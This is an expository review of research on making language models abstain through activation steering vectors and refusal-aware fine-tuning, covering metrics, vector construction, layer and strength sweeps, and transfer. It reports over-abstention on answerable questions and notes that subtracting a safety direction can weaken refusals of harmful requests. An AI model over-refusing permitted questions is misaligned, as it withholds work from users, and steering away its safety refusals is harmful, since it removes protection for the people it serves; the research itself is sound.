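# Abstention steering vectors and abstention fine-tuning on domains they were not built for

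## Two ways to make a model say "I don't know", and how they are scored

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one piece at a time, each a likely continuation of the text so far. When asked for a fact it never learned, it will usually give a plausible answer anyway, which researchers call a hallucination if it is false. A model abstains when it declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge or because the question has no determinate answer. Refusing a dangerous request is a different behavior, although the wording can be similar.

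The two main ways to make a model abstain more often are to add a vector to its internal activations while it runs and to train it further on questions it should decline. Both methods start from a limited set of questions, and it is not obvious that either keeps working on subjects and question formats outside that set.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues trace such guesses to both stages of training.

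In pretraining, the model learns the statistics of a large body of text. Writing only valid statements is at least as hard as judging whether a given statement is valid, and some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that would help the model judge them. Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate in generating statements is at least roughly twice the error rate in judging them. So if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

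Post-training, which turns the raw model into an assistant, could correct this, but the usual tests reward guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* on average, and abstaining earns zero, so even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday scores better on average than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. They propose stating a confidence target *t* in the question and subtracting *t*/(1−*t*) points for a wrong answer. Answering then earns *p* − (1−*p*)·*t*/(1−*t*) on average, which is positive only when *p* exceeds *t*. A wrong answer loses three points at a target of 75% and nine at 90%.

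Human feedback may add to the problem, since raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes in its summary of existing explanations. It also cites evidence that models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that the internal states of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, reflect whether a problem is solvable, yet the models still fail to abstain. Steering and fine-tuning both depend on this gap between internal signal and behavior, and would have little to work with if the signal were missing.

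### What makes a question unknown

Whether a question is unknown depends on the model, so researchers have to test each model, usually by sampling several answers and counting the correct ones. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) justifies this by treating a model's ability on a question as its expected accuracy over all the responses it might give, which the average accuracy over *k* sampled responses approximates.

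Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, sample ten answers per question. They count a question as known if at least seven answers are correct and unknown if at least seven are wrong, and they drop the rest. For the model Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA, a dataset that includes many obscure people, places and works, this removes 771 of 14,267 questions, or about 5%.

With only ten samples, a question that the model answers correctly half the time has a 17% chance of landing in the known set and the same chance of landing in the unknown set, by the binomial formula. Discarding the questions in the middle therefore reduces the noise in the labels but doesn't remove it.

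Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) use a stricter definition of "unknown" than Yang and colleagues in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They prompted Google's PaLM 2-S with ten different sets of worked examples, and for each set they took the model's most probable answer and 16 sampled answers. They labeled a question "Unknown" only if none of these answers was correct, which was the case for 36% of their questions. Another 17% were "WeaklyKnown", meaning that the most probable answer was always wrong but sampling sometimes produced the right one. For example, when asked what Scott McGrew does for a living, the model's most probable answers included film director and actor, while the samples included the correct answer, journalist. A question with two correct answers in ten would be unknown for Yang and colleagues but known for Gekhman and colleagues, so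 "unknown questions" can refer to rather different sets in different studies.

### Changing the activations or changing the weights

Current language models are transformers, which turn each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, or list of numbers, and pass it through a stack of layers. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) mainly studies Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 36 layers and 2,560 numbers per token. The numbers computed at each layer are called activations, and they differ for every input. The model's weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one question to the next.

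Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains that this is why the running total is called the "residual stream". Later papers take the idea from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). In the notation of *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the state after layer ℓ is the starting vector plus every update so far, and the stream is the only channel through which components in different layers communicate. Anything a developer adds to the stream at a middle layer is therefore available to all later layers.

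To steer a model, the developer computes a steering vector *v* in advance, picks a layer, and adds *c*·*v* to the activation *x* at that layer during each run, where *c* is the strength. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) obtained *v* by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for its opposite, such as "hate" from "love". For abstention, the usual contrast is between unknown and known questions. The weights don't change, so the developer can adjust the strength or switch the vector off for each question. But the intervention has to run every time, and a fixed vector shifts the activations the same way for known and unknown questions unless a gate tests the input to decide when to apply it.

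Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In refusal-aware fine-tuning, the examples are labeled by whether the model knows the answer, and the model is trained to abstain on those it does not know. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) replaced the model's wrong or uncertain responses with "I don't know" and trained on the result. The training method can be supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which imitates target answers; direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers; or group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a kind of reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model needs no added mechanism at run time, and it can in principle learn to treat different questions differently. However, its behavior is harder to adjust afterwards, and training can disturb facts the model already knew. CASAL, the method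 of Yang and colleagues, combines steering and fine-tuning by training one layer to reproduce steered activations.

### The four rates

Most of the relevant results come down to four rates, two for unknown questions and two for known ones:

- Abstention rate = abstentions on unknown questions ÷ all unknown questions
- Hallucination rate = wrong answers to unknown questions ÷ all unknown questions
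- Over-abstention = abstentions on known questions ÷ all known questions
- Accuracy on known questions = correct answers to known questions ÷ all known questions

Suppose we compare four hypothetical models on a test with 100 known and 100 unknown questions. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume they never guess an unknown answer correctly.

| Model | Abstention rate (unknown) | Hallucination rate | Over-abstention | Accuracy (known) |
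|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 30% | 70% | 3% | 97% |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Selective | 80% | 20% | 10% | 90% |
| Damaged | 80% | 20% | 2% | 70% |

The model that refuses everything never hallucinates but is useless, which its over-abstention rate shows. The damaged model is harder to detect because it matches the selective model on unknown questions and abstains less on known ones. Only its accuracy reveals the damage, since it answers 28 of the 100 known questions wrongly. Fine-tuning can cause this kind of damage. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), ordinary SFT cut accuracy on well-known facts by about 13 points, to roughly 80%, whereas training only on known facts kept it near 95%.

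On some real tests, a model that abstains selectively can score no better than one that refuses everything. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes a stress test of 100 questions that all call for abstention, so the share of correct responses equals the share of abstentions. A separate 50-item evaluation in the same paper included answerable questions, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, when instructed to abstain if evidence was lacking, declined 10% of the answerable ones.

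*KGHaluBench* (2026) shows the opposite problem, where the hallucination rate alone makes two models look further apart in knowledge than they are. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave responses that matched the reference descriptions 38.8% of the time, yet their hallucination rates were 30.0% and 58.7%. The rates differ because Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma under 3%, figures obtained by subtraction. GPT-oss-20B declined 56% of all the benchmark's questions, which the benchmark's developers regard as a failure in itself.

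Combining the rates into one number helps only partly. The honesty score in *Alignment for Honesty* averages the abstention score on questions the model cannot answer with one minus over-abstention. A model that refuses everything gets (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, and so does a model that never abstains. Overall accuracy with credit for proper abstentions is worse, because it depends on the mix of questions. Under Yang and colleagues' labels, a Llama-3.1-8B that refused everything would score about 89% on their entity dataset, where most questions are unknown, and 24% on the trivia dataset TriviaQA. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention research by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), therefore recommends reporting several measures side by side.

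Papers also use the same name for different measures. Itai and colleagues calculate the abstention rate over only the questions that call for abstention, while Wen and colleagues calculate it over all questions. The denominator of the survey's "abstention recall" also includes wrong answers to answerable questions. By this definition, the damaged model above has a recall of 80/128, or 62.5%, although it abstains on 80% of unknown questions.

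Yang and colleagues identify abstentions by searching each response for phrases from a fixed list. On unknown questions, they count any response without a listed phrase as a hallucination, even if it is a lucky guess. The list for known questions includes "difficult to", which could easily appear in an ordinary answer. For the untreated model on PopQA, they report 18.2% refusals and 91.1% accuracy on known questions. These add up to more than 100%, which is possible because a response that hedges and then gives the right answer counts as both.

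Using a second language model as the judge is more flexible. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used one that reached 88% accuracy against human annotation. Even a correctly identified abstention may contain falsehoods. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about things that do not exist, includes a manual check of 64 abstentions. Of these, 23 made specific factual claims about related things, and 11 of those 23 contained false or invented information. A low hallucination rate therefore does not guarantee that the responses contain no invented information.

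### Three kinds of novelty

A test can differ in three ways from the questions used to build a vector or train a model, and some may be harder than others.

The simplest case is a new subject, where the developer builds on questions about films and tests on questions about cities. Both the wording and the share of questions the model can answer change. Within PopQA, Yang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B knew 508 of 645 capitals but only 33 of 584 birthplaces. An intervention tuned on a subject the model mostly doesn't know could do much more harm on one it mostly knows.

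Changing the format of a question can by itself change how often a model abstains, even when the fact being tested stays the same. A closed-book question gives the model only the question, while other formats add a passage to read or options to choose from. Reasoning mode, in which the model writes out a chain of steps before answering, can also affect abstention by itself. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added an "Unknown" option to multiple-choice and true/false questions, and the share of responses choosing it ranged from 0.2% in one setting to 69.4% in another. The paper concludes that the presence of an extra option, more than its meaning, triggers the behavior. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the versions they were derived from and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. The reasoning models often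 gave a definite final answer even after expressing uncertainty in their chain of steps.

Itai and colleagues give three reasons for a model to abstain: the question is ambiguous, the model lacks the knowledge, or answering would conflict with human values. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that title. Asking who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist, is an example of missing knowledge. Conflicts with human values lead to safety refusals. Kirichenko and colleagues leave safety aside and list six scenarios: no agreed answer exists, the question rests on a false premise, the answer has changed since training, it depends on personal opinion, the context lacks a needed detail, or the user's intent is unclear. Across their 20 datasets, abstention ranges from almost perfect on one set of unanswerable questions to almost none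 on MediQ, a medical dataset.

Abstention steering and fine-tuning both usually start from a single type of question, those whose answers the model doesn't know, so comparing how well they transfer mainly means testing them on new subjects and new formats. A new format can also change the reason for abstaining. When a passage omits the answer, the model should decline because the text lacks it, regardless of what the model learned in training, so a failure could come from the new format or the new reason. The label "out of domain" can refer to any of these changes. Yang and colleagues, for example, train on TriviaQA and test on a separate set of questions about songs, films, cities and athletes, which is a new dataset but still one of short factual questions.

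## Building a vector from known and unknown questions

An abstention vector is usually a difference in means, the average activation on unknown questions minus the average on known ones. Choosing the questions is harder than calculating the vector, because the vector reflects every consistent difference between the two sets, including differences unrelated to the model's knowledge.

### The calculation

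Itai and colleagues write out the procedure in full. At a given layer it has six steps:

1. Collect *N* unknown questions and *M* known ones.
2. Run the model on each question *q* and record the activation *x*(*q*) at one chosen token, usually the last token of the prompt.
3. Average each set: *u* = (1/*N*)·Σ*x*(*q*) over the unknown questions, and *k* = (1/*M*)·Σ*x*(*q*) over the known ones.
4. Subtract: *r* = *u* − *k*.
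5. Normalize: *v* = *r*/‖*r*‖, where ‖*r*‖ is the length of *r*, so that *v* has length 1.
6. Add the vector to the activation for a new question: *x*′ = *x* + *c*·*v*.

The last token is a natural choice because each token's activation can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last one can reflect the whole question. The length of *r* varies between layers and between pairs of sets, so normalizing it makes the strength *c* equal to the size of the push. Some researchers multiply the raw difference instead, so their strengths aren't directly comparable. For example, a multiplier of 2 on a difference of length 5 gives the same push as a strength of 10 on the unit vector.

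The vector can include an unwanted difference between the known and unknown questions. Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first rises when the model lacks the answer, and the second rises when the question mentions a recent year. If the unknown questions average (4, 4) and the known ones (1, 0), then *r* = (3, 4), its length is 5, and *v* = (0.6, 0.8). At a strength of 10, the vector adds 6 to the first number and 8 to the second, so its larger effect is on recency. If the known questions had mentioned recent years just as often, they would average (1, 4), *r* would be (3, 0), and the vector would change only the first number.

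Collecting more questions of the same kind would not fix the first vector, because averaging over a larger set shrinks accidental differences but not systematic ones. The number of questions doesn't seem to be the main constraint anyway, since Itai and colleagues used 64 pairs for each reason to abstain and cite earlier work that found effective directions with 20 and 128 pairs. Nobody can spot the problem by looking at the vector either, because real activations have thousands of unlabeled numbers.

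### Where the two sets come from

One option is to contrast questions about real things with questions about invented ones. Itai and colleagues took questions from Natural Questions, a standard question-answering dataset, and had Kimi-K3 replace the real person or work in each with a fictional one of the same type. The two versions of a question are otherwise identical, which keeps phrasing out of the vector, and these pairs steered Qwen3-4B more strongly than pairs from unrelated datasets did. However, the labels depend on whether the person or work exists, not on what Qwen3-4B knows. The pairs therefore leave out real but obscure people and places, which probably cause more hallucinations in practice than fictional ones do. A question about a real novel is also labeled answerable even if the model would get it wrong.

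Sorting by the model's own answers better separates what it knows from what it doesn't. Yang and colleagues sort individual questions using ten sampled answers to each, whereas Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, sort whole entities. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and prompted Google's Gemma 2 models to complete facts about each one. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They acknowledge that some labels will be wrong, since a model can correctly guess facts about an entity it doesn't know or miss the facts they checked about one it does.

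Both versions discard the borderline cases, which makes the averages cleaner but leaves the vector with no information from the questions where it is hardest to decide whether to answer or abstain. Sorting by answers also doesn't balance the subjects. In Yang and colleagues' labels for PopQA, for instance, most capitals are known and most birthplaces unknown, so a difference in means would partly point away from capitals and toward birthplaces.

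A third source is reading comprehension, where the unknown set consists of questions that the passage doesn't answer. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) used 2,000 questions from the SQuAD dataset, half of them unanswerable, to fit a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. The weights form a direction, as a steering vector does, but Heindrich and colleagues used the probe only to detect unanswerable questions. At layer 31 of Gemma 2, it was about 90% accurate on SQuAD. It also did well on equations in which a variable had no given value.

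The probe did badly on questions that named a person and asked for their age. The passage never contains the age in these questions, so whether they are answerable depends on whether the model has learned about the person, and a contrast built from passages includes no such cases. When Heindrich and colleagues instead fitted the probe on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, transfer generally got worse. They point out that every unanswerable BoolQ question comes from pairing a passage with a question from a similar item, so the dataset represents only one way for a question to be unanswerable.

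One can also sort questions by what the model did, comparing those it declined with those it answered wrongly. The resulting direction separates two responses to missing knowledge and may have little to do with whether the knowledge is missing.

### How recency got into a vector

Kazei (2026) examined this last contrast in the most detail, in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*. Kazei designed a benchmark of 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema, generated with Google's Gemini. Some concerned well-known facts from before the tested model's training cutoff, some obscure facts from before it, and some events after it. The tested model, the small Qwen3-1.7B, answered 235 correctly, answered 402 wrongly and declined 147.

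All 147 refusals were on post-cutoff questions, compared with 246 (61%) of the 402 wrong answers, so the two sets differed in recency before any averaging. The model declined none of the obscure older questions, though it got 102 of them wrong. Nearly every post-cutoff question named a year, and a classifier that saw only the words of the question could tell refusals from wrong answers with 82% accuracy, compared with 73% for always guessing "wrong" and 89% for a probe on the activations. Anyone building a vector could run the same check on their own two sets, because wording that separates the sets is likely to end up in the vector.

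Kazei then compared the raw difference in means with the direction of the probe. At the final layer the two had a cosine similarity of 0.46 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Kazei also passed each direction through the part of the model that turns an activation into scores for the next token. The ten highest-scoring tokens for the probe direction were all versions of "as", because the model nearly always began its refusals with "As of my knowledge cutoff". The highest-scoring tokens for the difference in means included both "as" and time words such as "current", "currently" and "present". When Kazei used only the post-cutoff questions, the time words dominated the difference in means.

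The difference in means is the vector between the two sets' averages, so it does not account for variation within each set. In length, 96% of it lay in the two dimensions along which the activations varied most. Questions vary along such dimensions for many reasons, including their topic. A probe has to classify individual questions, so it gives less weight to dimensions in which questions of the same class are widely scattered. Only 47% of the probe direction's length lay in the same two dimensions.

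It is less clear how much this matters for steering. Some of the time-related words may be part of the refusals themselves, since a model that declines a question about a recent film may well write that "there is currently no announcement". When Kazei steered the model and graded whole answers, the steering used the probe direction and two others but not the difference in means, so these tests don't show the effect of adding the extra content. The model is also very small, and it graded its own answers (a separate grader agreed on 87%). An automated audit flagged 22 of the 400 unverified reference answers to post-cutoff questions as wrong or based on a false premise.

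The probe direction was narrow in another way, as it seems to have mostly captured the model's habitual opening words. Kazei added it once, at the last token of the prompt, for 30 post-cutoff questions that the model had answered wrongly. When the added vector was about as long as the activation itself, 97% of the responses began like a refusal, but only 30% were refusals. The rest gave an answer, as in "As of 2024, the film was directed by" followed by a wrong name. Forcing the model to begin with "As", without steering, produced refusals in 37% of cases. A vector built from refusals that all begin the same way is likely to have this problem, particularly at the final layer, where the activation is one step away from the choice of the first word.

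### Taking a direction from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder offers a way to get a direction without averaging over labeled questions. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train to split a model's activations into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In the notation of Ferrando and colleagues, it computes a list of feature strengths *a*(*x*) from an activation *x* and rebuilds the activation as

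*x* ≈ *a*₁(*x*)·*d*₁ + *a*₂(*x*)·*d*₂ + … + *b*,

where each *d* is a fixed direction belonging to one feature and *b* is a constant. The training penalizes both the error in the rebuilt activation and the number of active features. Because there are so few active features, many of them correspond to something a person can recognize, such as a topic or a tone. Turning up feature *j* amounts to adding a multiple of *d*ⱼ to the activation, so each feature comes with its own steering vector.

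The autoencoder learns its features from large amounts of unlabeled general text, so the labeled questions are needed only to choose a feature. Ferrando and colleagues scored each feature by the share of unknown entities on which it was active minus the share of known ones. They computed this score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. A feature that scores 0.8 on players and 0.2 on cities therefore ranks below one that scores 0.5 on all four types, even if the first has a higher average. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random text.

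The selected feature responded to an altered film title, "20 Angry Men", and to a misspelled "Michael Joordan". On 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff, features for unknown entities were active more often and features for known entities less often. Adding the selected feature's direction also made the chat version of Gemma 2 decline questions about all four types of entity.

With this method, a narrow set of questions can't distort the direction itself, but it can still lead to the wrong choice of feature. Heindrich and colleagues chose features by their accuracy on SQuAD, where the best reached about 80%, and found that they transferred unevenly to other datasets. Good features for the yes/no questions, the equations and the named people did exist at an earlier layer, but the search on SQuAD hadn't picked them. Combining several features improved accuracy on SQuAD but didn't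 beat the best single feature on the other datasets. Taking the lowest score over several types, as Ferrando and colleagues did, guards against this to some extent, but only for types in the set. Players, films, cities and songs are all named things with facts attached, so the rule doesn't show whether a feature works on questions that are ambiguous or that a passage leaves unanswered.

Some models may not have a suitable feature. Kazei searched 32,768 features for Qwen3-1.7B and found one that produced the "As" opening, but none that specifically marked wrong answers. The features most typical of wrong answers reflected topic, phrasing and formatting. This is weak evidence that the model lacks such a feature, because the autoencoder came from a version of the model without chat training and captured only about half of the variation in the activations. In Gemma 2, by contrast, a feature for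 unknown entities was found.

### Matched questions and a shared refusal component

A more direct way to deal with contamination is to match the questions. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for two kinds of refusal in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. Each of their 213 sets contains four questions with nearly the same wording: one the model should decline for lack of knowledge, one it should decline for safety, and an answerable control for each. In the example they gave to the model that wrote the controls, the questions ask for the phone numbers of a character in a novel, a named neighbor, the Library of Congress, and the management office of the user's building.

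GPT-4o-mini wrote 600 candidate pairs of refusal questions, and a series of automatic checks reduced them to 269 complete sets. Son and colleagues then kept only the sets in which all six of their models refused both refusal questions and responded to both controls. The models were Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each in its original form and after further training on both kinds of refusal. This filter removes borderline cases even more thoroughly than sorting by sampled answers does, and it means that the models already decline every knowledge question in the final set. The 20 categories are also unusual for a study of knowledge because they include personal data, forged documents, malware and weapons.

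For each kind of refusal, Son and colleagues averaged the difference between a question and its control over the 213 sets, which for paired questions equals the difference in means. The knowledge and safety vectors were similar, with cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. Son and colleagues then took the direction halfway between the two as the common component. Each unit vector had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 along it, with a remainder of length 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths follow from the cosines, because two unit vectors with cosine *s* each have a length of √((1+*s*)/2) along the direction halfway between them, which for *s* = 0.70 is 0.92. Even two unrelated vectors would each have a length of 0.71 along it, so the second result isn't independent evidence of a common component.

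Their transfer test is more informative. A probe trained to separate safety refusals from their controls was 81% to 86% accurate on the knowledge questions. A probe trained on the knowledge questions was only 58% to 63% accurate on the safety questions, where guessing would give 50%. The gap also appeared in two newer models, after training in the opposite order, and on a separate collection of 125 matched sets.

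Son and colleagues conclude that the models first commit to refusing and determine the reason in the last layers. On its own kind of question, the knowledge probe was more accurate than the safety probe, at 95% to 96% against 82% to 86%. It may have relied on a cue, such as an unfamiliar name, that works very well within a narrow set of questions but is of little use outside it. High accuracy on the questions used to build a direction therefore does not guarantee that the direction will transfer.

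Itai and colleagues found much less overlap. In Qwen3-4B, the most effective directions for ambiguity, missing knowledge and safety had cosines of 0.09 to 0.19 with one another. The comparison isn't exact, because these directions came from slightly different layers, while Son and colleagues reported the layer with the best agreement. The choice of questions probably matters more. Itai and colleagues included fictional-entity questions whether or not the model declined to answer them, so their knowledge vector should mostly reflect the fictional entity. Son and colleagues used only questions that every model refused, so their two vectors shared the act of refusing.

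Finally, to test whether the vectors change behavior, they added each one to the activations of the three further-trained models on the answerable controls and counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and "unfortunately". Both vectors raised the refusal rate, strongly in Llama, moderately in Qwen and slightly in Gemma. Each also raised it on the other kind of control. In one example, adding only the part specific to knowledge made the refusal sound more like a lack of information, and adding the part specific to safety made it sound more like a policy.

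All of these extra refusals are over-abstention, since the controls have answers. The test shows that the vectors can cause refusals, but not that they cause them on the right questions. The 213 knowledge questions couldn't show this either, because the models already declined all of them. The test was also in-domain, because the controls come from the same sets used to build the vectors.

### What a shared component predicts for new domains

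If an abstention vector is mostly a general push toward refusing, it should work on subjects and formats that were not in the building set, since a word like "sorry" is not specific to films or cities. The same generality makes the vector unlikely to be selective. Suppose a model refuses when a weighted sum of its activation, *w*·*x*, passes some threshold. Steering changes the sum to *w*·*x* + *c*·(*w*·*v*). The added term is the same for every question, so it can't change their order. As the strength *c* increases, the model will first refuse the questions that were already closest to the threshold, and then known questions too.

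On this simplified account, the abstention rate on unknown questions should carry over well to new domains, and over-abstention should rise with it. The steered model's selectivity would depend on whether the model was already closer to refusing unknown questions than known ones in that domain. Kazei's results show some sign of this. A push of about 0.3 times the length of the activation raised the share of refusal-like openings from 10% to 50% on questions the model had answered wrongly, but only from 0% to 10% on questions it had answered correctly. At about 0.9 times, the shares were 97% on the first group and 63% on the second, and 30% of the previously correct answers had become wrong.

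A shared component would also make it risky to steer in the opposite direction, for example to reduce over-abstention. Itai and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B who played a character who doesn't exist in the film *When We First Met*, and the model did not recall any such character. After they subtracted the safety direction, it named an invented actress. They warn that, conversely, a vector meant to make a model less hesitant about facts could weaken its refusals of harmful requests.

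## Choosing the layer and the strength

To use a steering vector, a developer has to choose which layer to add it to and how large to make it. The same vector can do almost nothing at one layer and turn the model's output into repetitive nonsense at another. Developers usually try many combinations on a set of questions and keep the best one, so the chosen setting depends on those questions as well as on the model.

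### How a sweep works

A careful sweep uses three separate groups of questions: a building set, a validation set and a test set.

1. Compute a vector at every layer from the building set.
2. For every layer and several strengths, run the model on the validation questions with the vector added. Record how often it abstains on the unknown questions and on the known ones.
3. Keep the combination that scores best under a rule chosen in advance.
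4. Run that one combination on the test set and report the result.

The test questions have to stay out of step 3 because the best-scoring of many settings usually owes part of its score to luck. With 128 questions, a measured abstention rate near 50% has a standard error of about 4.4 points. If 30 settings were equally good and their errors were independent, the best one would appear about nine points better than it is. In practice all the settings use the same questions, which makes their errors similar and reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it.

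*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), which compares different activations as sources for steering vectors, is a good example of how to choose the layer and strength. For each of five random splits, it selects both using only validation questions, then scores that choice on separate test questions. This guards against settings that do well by chance, but not against a change of domain, since the validation and test questions come from the same data.

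The scoring rule in step 3 matters too. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) studied questions about a passage that may not contain the answer. They told the model to reply "unanswerable" in that case, and computed a difference in means at every layer and at several tokens after the question. They then added each candidate vector to the activations and measured the probability *p* that the reply would begin with the first token of "unanswerable". They chose the vector with the highest average of log *p* − log(1 − *p*) over the validation questions.

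Half of those validation questions were answerable, and the rule rewards abstaining on them too. A vector that makes the model decline everything would therefore score very well. At a strength of 2, the chosen vectors made the models abstain on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones, averaged over the datasets. Over-abstention under steering matters less for Lavi and colleagues' main goal, detecting unanswerable questions, but the rule would be a poor way to choose a setting for actual use.

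In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) used a rule that penalizes blanket refusal. The score is the harmonic mean 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is accuracy on answerable questions and *b* is the abstention rate on unanswerable ones. A model with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.8 scores about 0.85. A model that refuses everything has *a* = 0 and scores 0, but it would get 0.5 on the honesty score described earlier.

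### A full sweep of Qwen3-4B

Itai and colleagues ran the most thorough sweep of abstention vectors. They added and subtracted each of their three vectors, for ambiguity, missing knowledge and safety, at strengths of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 at every layer of Qwen3-4B except the last, or about 350 combinations per vector. They plotted the effect of steering layer by layer, as Yang and colleagues did in the CASAL paper. Leaving out the last layer is reasonable, because a vector taken there may reflect little more than the next word, as Kazei's mostly did.

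For each reason, the test set had 128 pairs, none of them used to build the vectors. Qwen3-4B answered every question three times, and a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, judged whether each response was an abstention. The experiments, including a second model and a repeat without reasoning, took about 1,310 hours on high-end graphics processors. The judge used 800 of those hours.

The vectors had their strongest effects in the middle layers of the 36-layer model. Adding the ambiguity or missing-knowledge vector at some of these layers raised the abstention rate on its own kind of question. Adding the safety vector couldn't raise abstention on harmful requests because the model already refused all of them. Subtracting any of the three vectors lowered the abstention rate on its own kind of question. The most effective layers were 20 for ambiguity, 19 for missing knowledge and 17 for safety.

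In one example, when asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, the untreated model answered 1940. With the ambiguity vector added at layer 19 and a strength of 16, it said there were several bills and asked which one the user meant. Subtracting a vector had the opposite effect. When asked about a baseball team that doesn't exist, the untreated model said it didn't recognize the team, but after Itai and colleagues subtracted the missing-knowledge vector, it gave an exact date for the team's last no-hitter.

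Steering in the early layers often made responses degenerate, for example into repeated tokens. Itai and colleagues flagged every setting in which this happened to more than 10% of responses, and they excluded the early layers from their analysis for this reason. One possible explanation is that residual stream activations tend to grow from layer to layer, so steering at strength 16 changes an early activation proportionally more than a late one. A change made early also passes through more layers. Effects generally grew with strength, but at 32 some settings passed the 10% threshold, so the main results use 16.

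Over-abstention rose with abstention. Adding any of the three vectors at some layers made the model decline more of the answerable questions, and this over-abstention began at moderate strengths, as the threshold account in the previous section predicts.

The judge only detected abstentions, so the sweep also doesn't show whether the remaining answers were still correct. The damaged model in the first section's table, which abstains on 80% of unknown questions but gets many known ones wrong, would score very well in this sweep. Itai and colleagues checked the quality of the steered answers only by reading examples.

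### Matched pairs, random vectors and reasoning mode

Vectors built from Itai and colleagues' matched pairs steered Qwen3-4B more strongly than vectors built from independently sourced questions. For missing knowledge, the independent version contrasted questions from FictionalQA, a dataset about an invented world, with ordinary questions from Natural Questions. The matched vectors were stronger for all three reasons for abstaining and in both steering directions, and they had a noticeable effect even at low strengths.

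This doesn't necessarily mean that the matched vectors were more selective. The unit vector (0.6, 0.8) in the previous section's example had a component of only 0.6 along the useful dimension, so a strength of 16 would push that dimension by 9.6. A contaminated vector can therefore look weak because it needs a higher strength. The independently sourced vectors also had a smaller effect on over-abstention, which fits this explanation. A better comparison would adjust the strengths until both vectors caused the same over-abstention and then compare abstention on unknown questions. The test questions also came from the matched construction, which probably favored the matched vectors.

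Random vectors of the same length had no clear effect at any strength, although Itai and colleagues ran this control only once. The changes in abstention therefore depend on the vector's direction, not just on disturbing the activations.

Reasoning made little difference to the pattern across layers. At a strength of 16, the layer-by-layer curves with and without reasoning had an average correlation of 0.94 for abstention and 0.93 for over-abstention. The curves therefore rise and fall at mostly the same layers, though their levels could still differ. This is some evidence that a sweep in one mode can identify suitable layers for the other, at least when the questions stay the same.

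Strengths don't carry over easily between models. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the second model, the raw differences in means were about a tenth as long as in Qwen3-4B, so Itai and colleagues tried strengths of 0.25 to 8 instead. Even with normalized vectors, the same strength can be large for one model and small for another.

Itai and colleagues say they did not test generalization to other distributions and leave that to future work. The pairs used to build the vectors and the pairs used to test them were constructed the same way, from the same source datasets and with the same kinds of templates. They describe no separate validation set, and they chose which layer to plot for each vector by the size of its effect on the test questions, which probably makes the curves look somewhat better than they would on new questions. The sweep therefore shows where in the network the vectors work, but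 not whether one setting would work on a different set of questions.

### Detecting and steering can favor different layers

One could choose a layer with less compute by measuring how well the activations separate known and unknown questions, which requires no text generation. Itai and colleagues calculated the Fisher discriminant ratio, which compares the distance between the two groups' averages with the spread within each group. The ratio peaked at layer 23 for missing knowledge and layer 21 for safety, somewhat later than the layers where steering worked best (19 and 17, respectively). It had no clear peak in the middle layers for ambiguity, even though steering worked there.

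In their main experiments, Hasanov and colleagues steered LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B, which answers questions about images, by adding directions from a sparse autoencoder. The best single feature at layer 24 separated abstentions from correct answers almost perfectly on the questions used to choose it, with an AUROC of 0.998 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). The best feature at layer 16 reached only 0.872. Steering at layer 16 still worked better on MM-UPD, one of their two image benchmarks, while layer 24 was better on the other, UNK-VQA.

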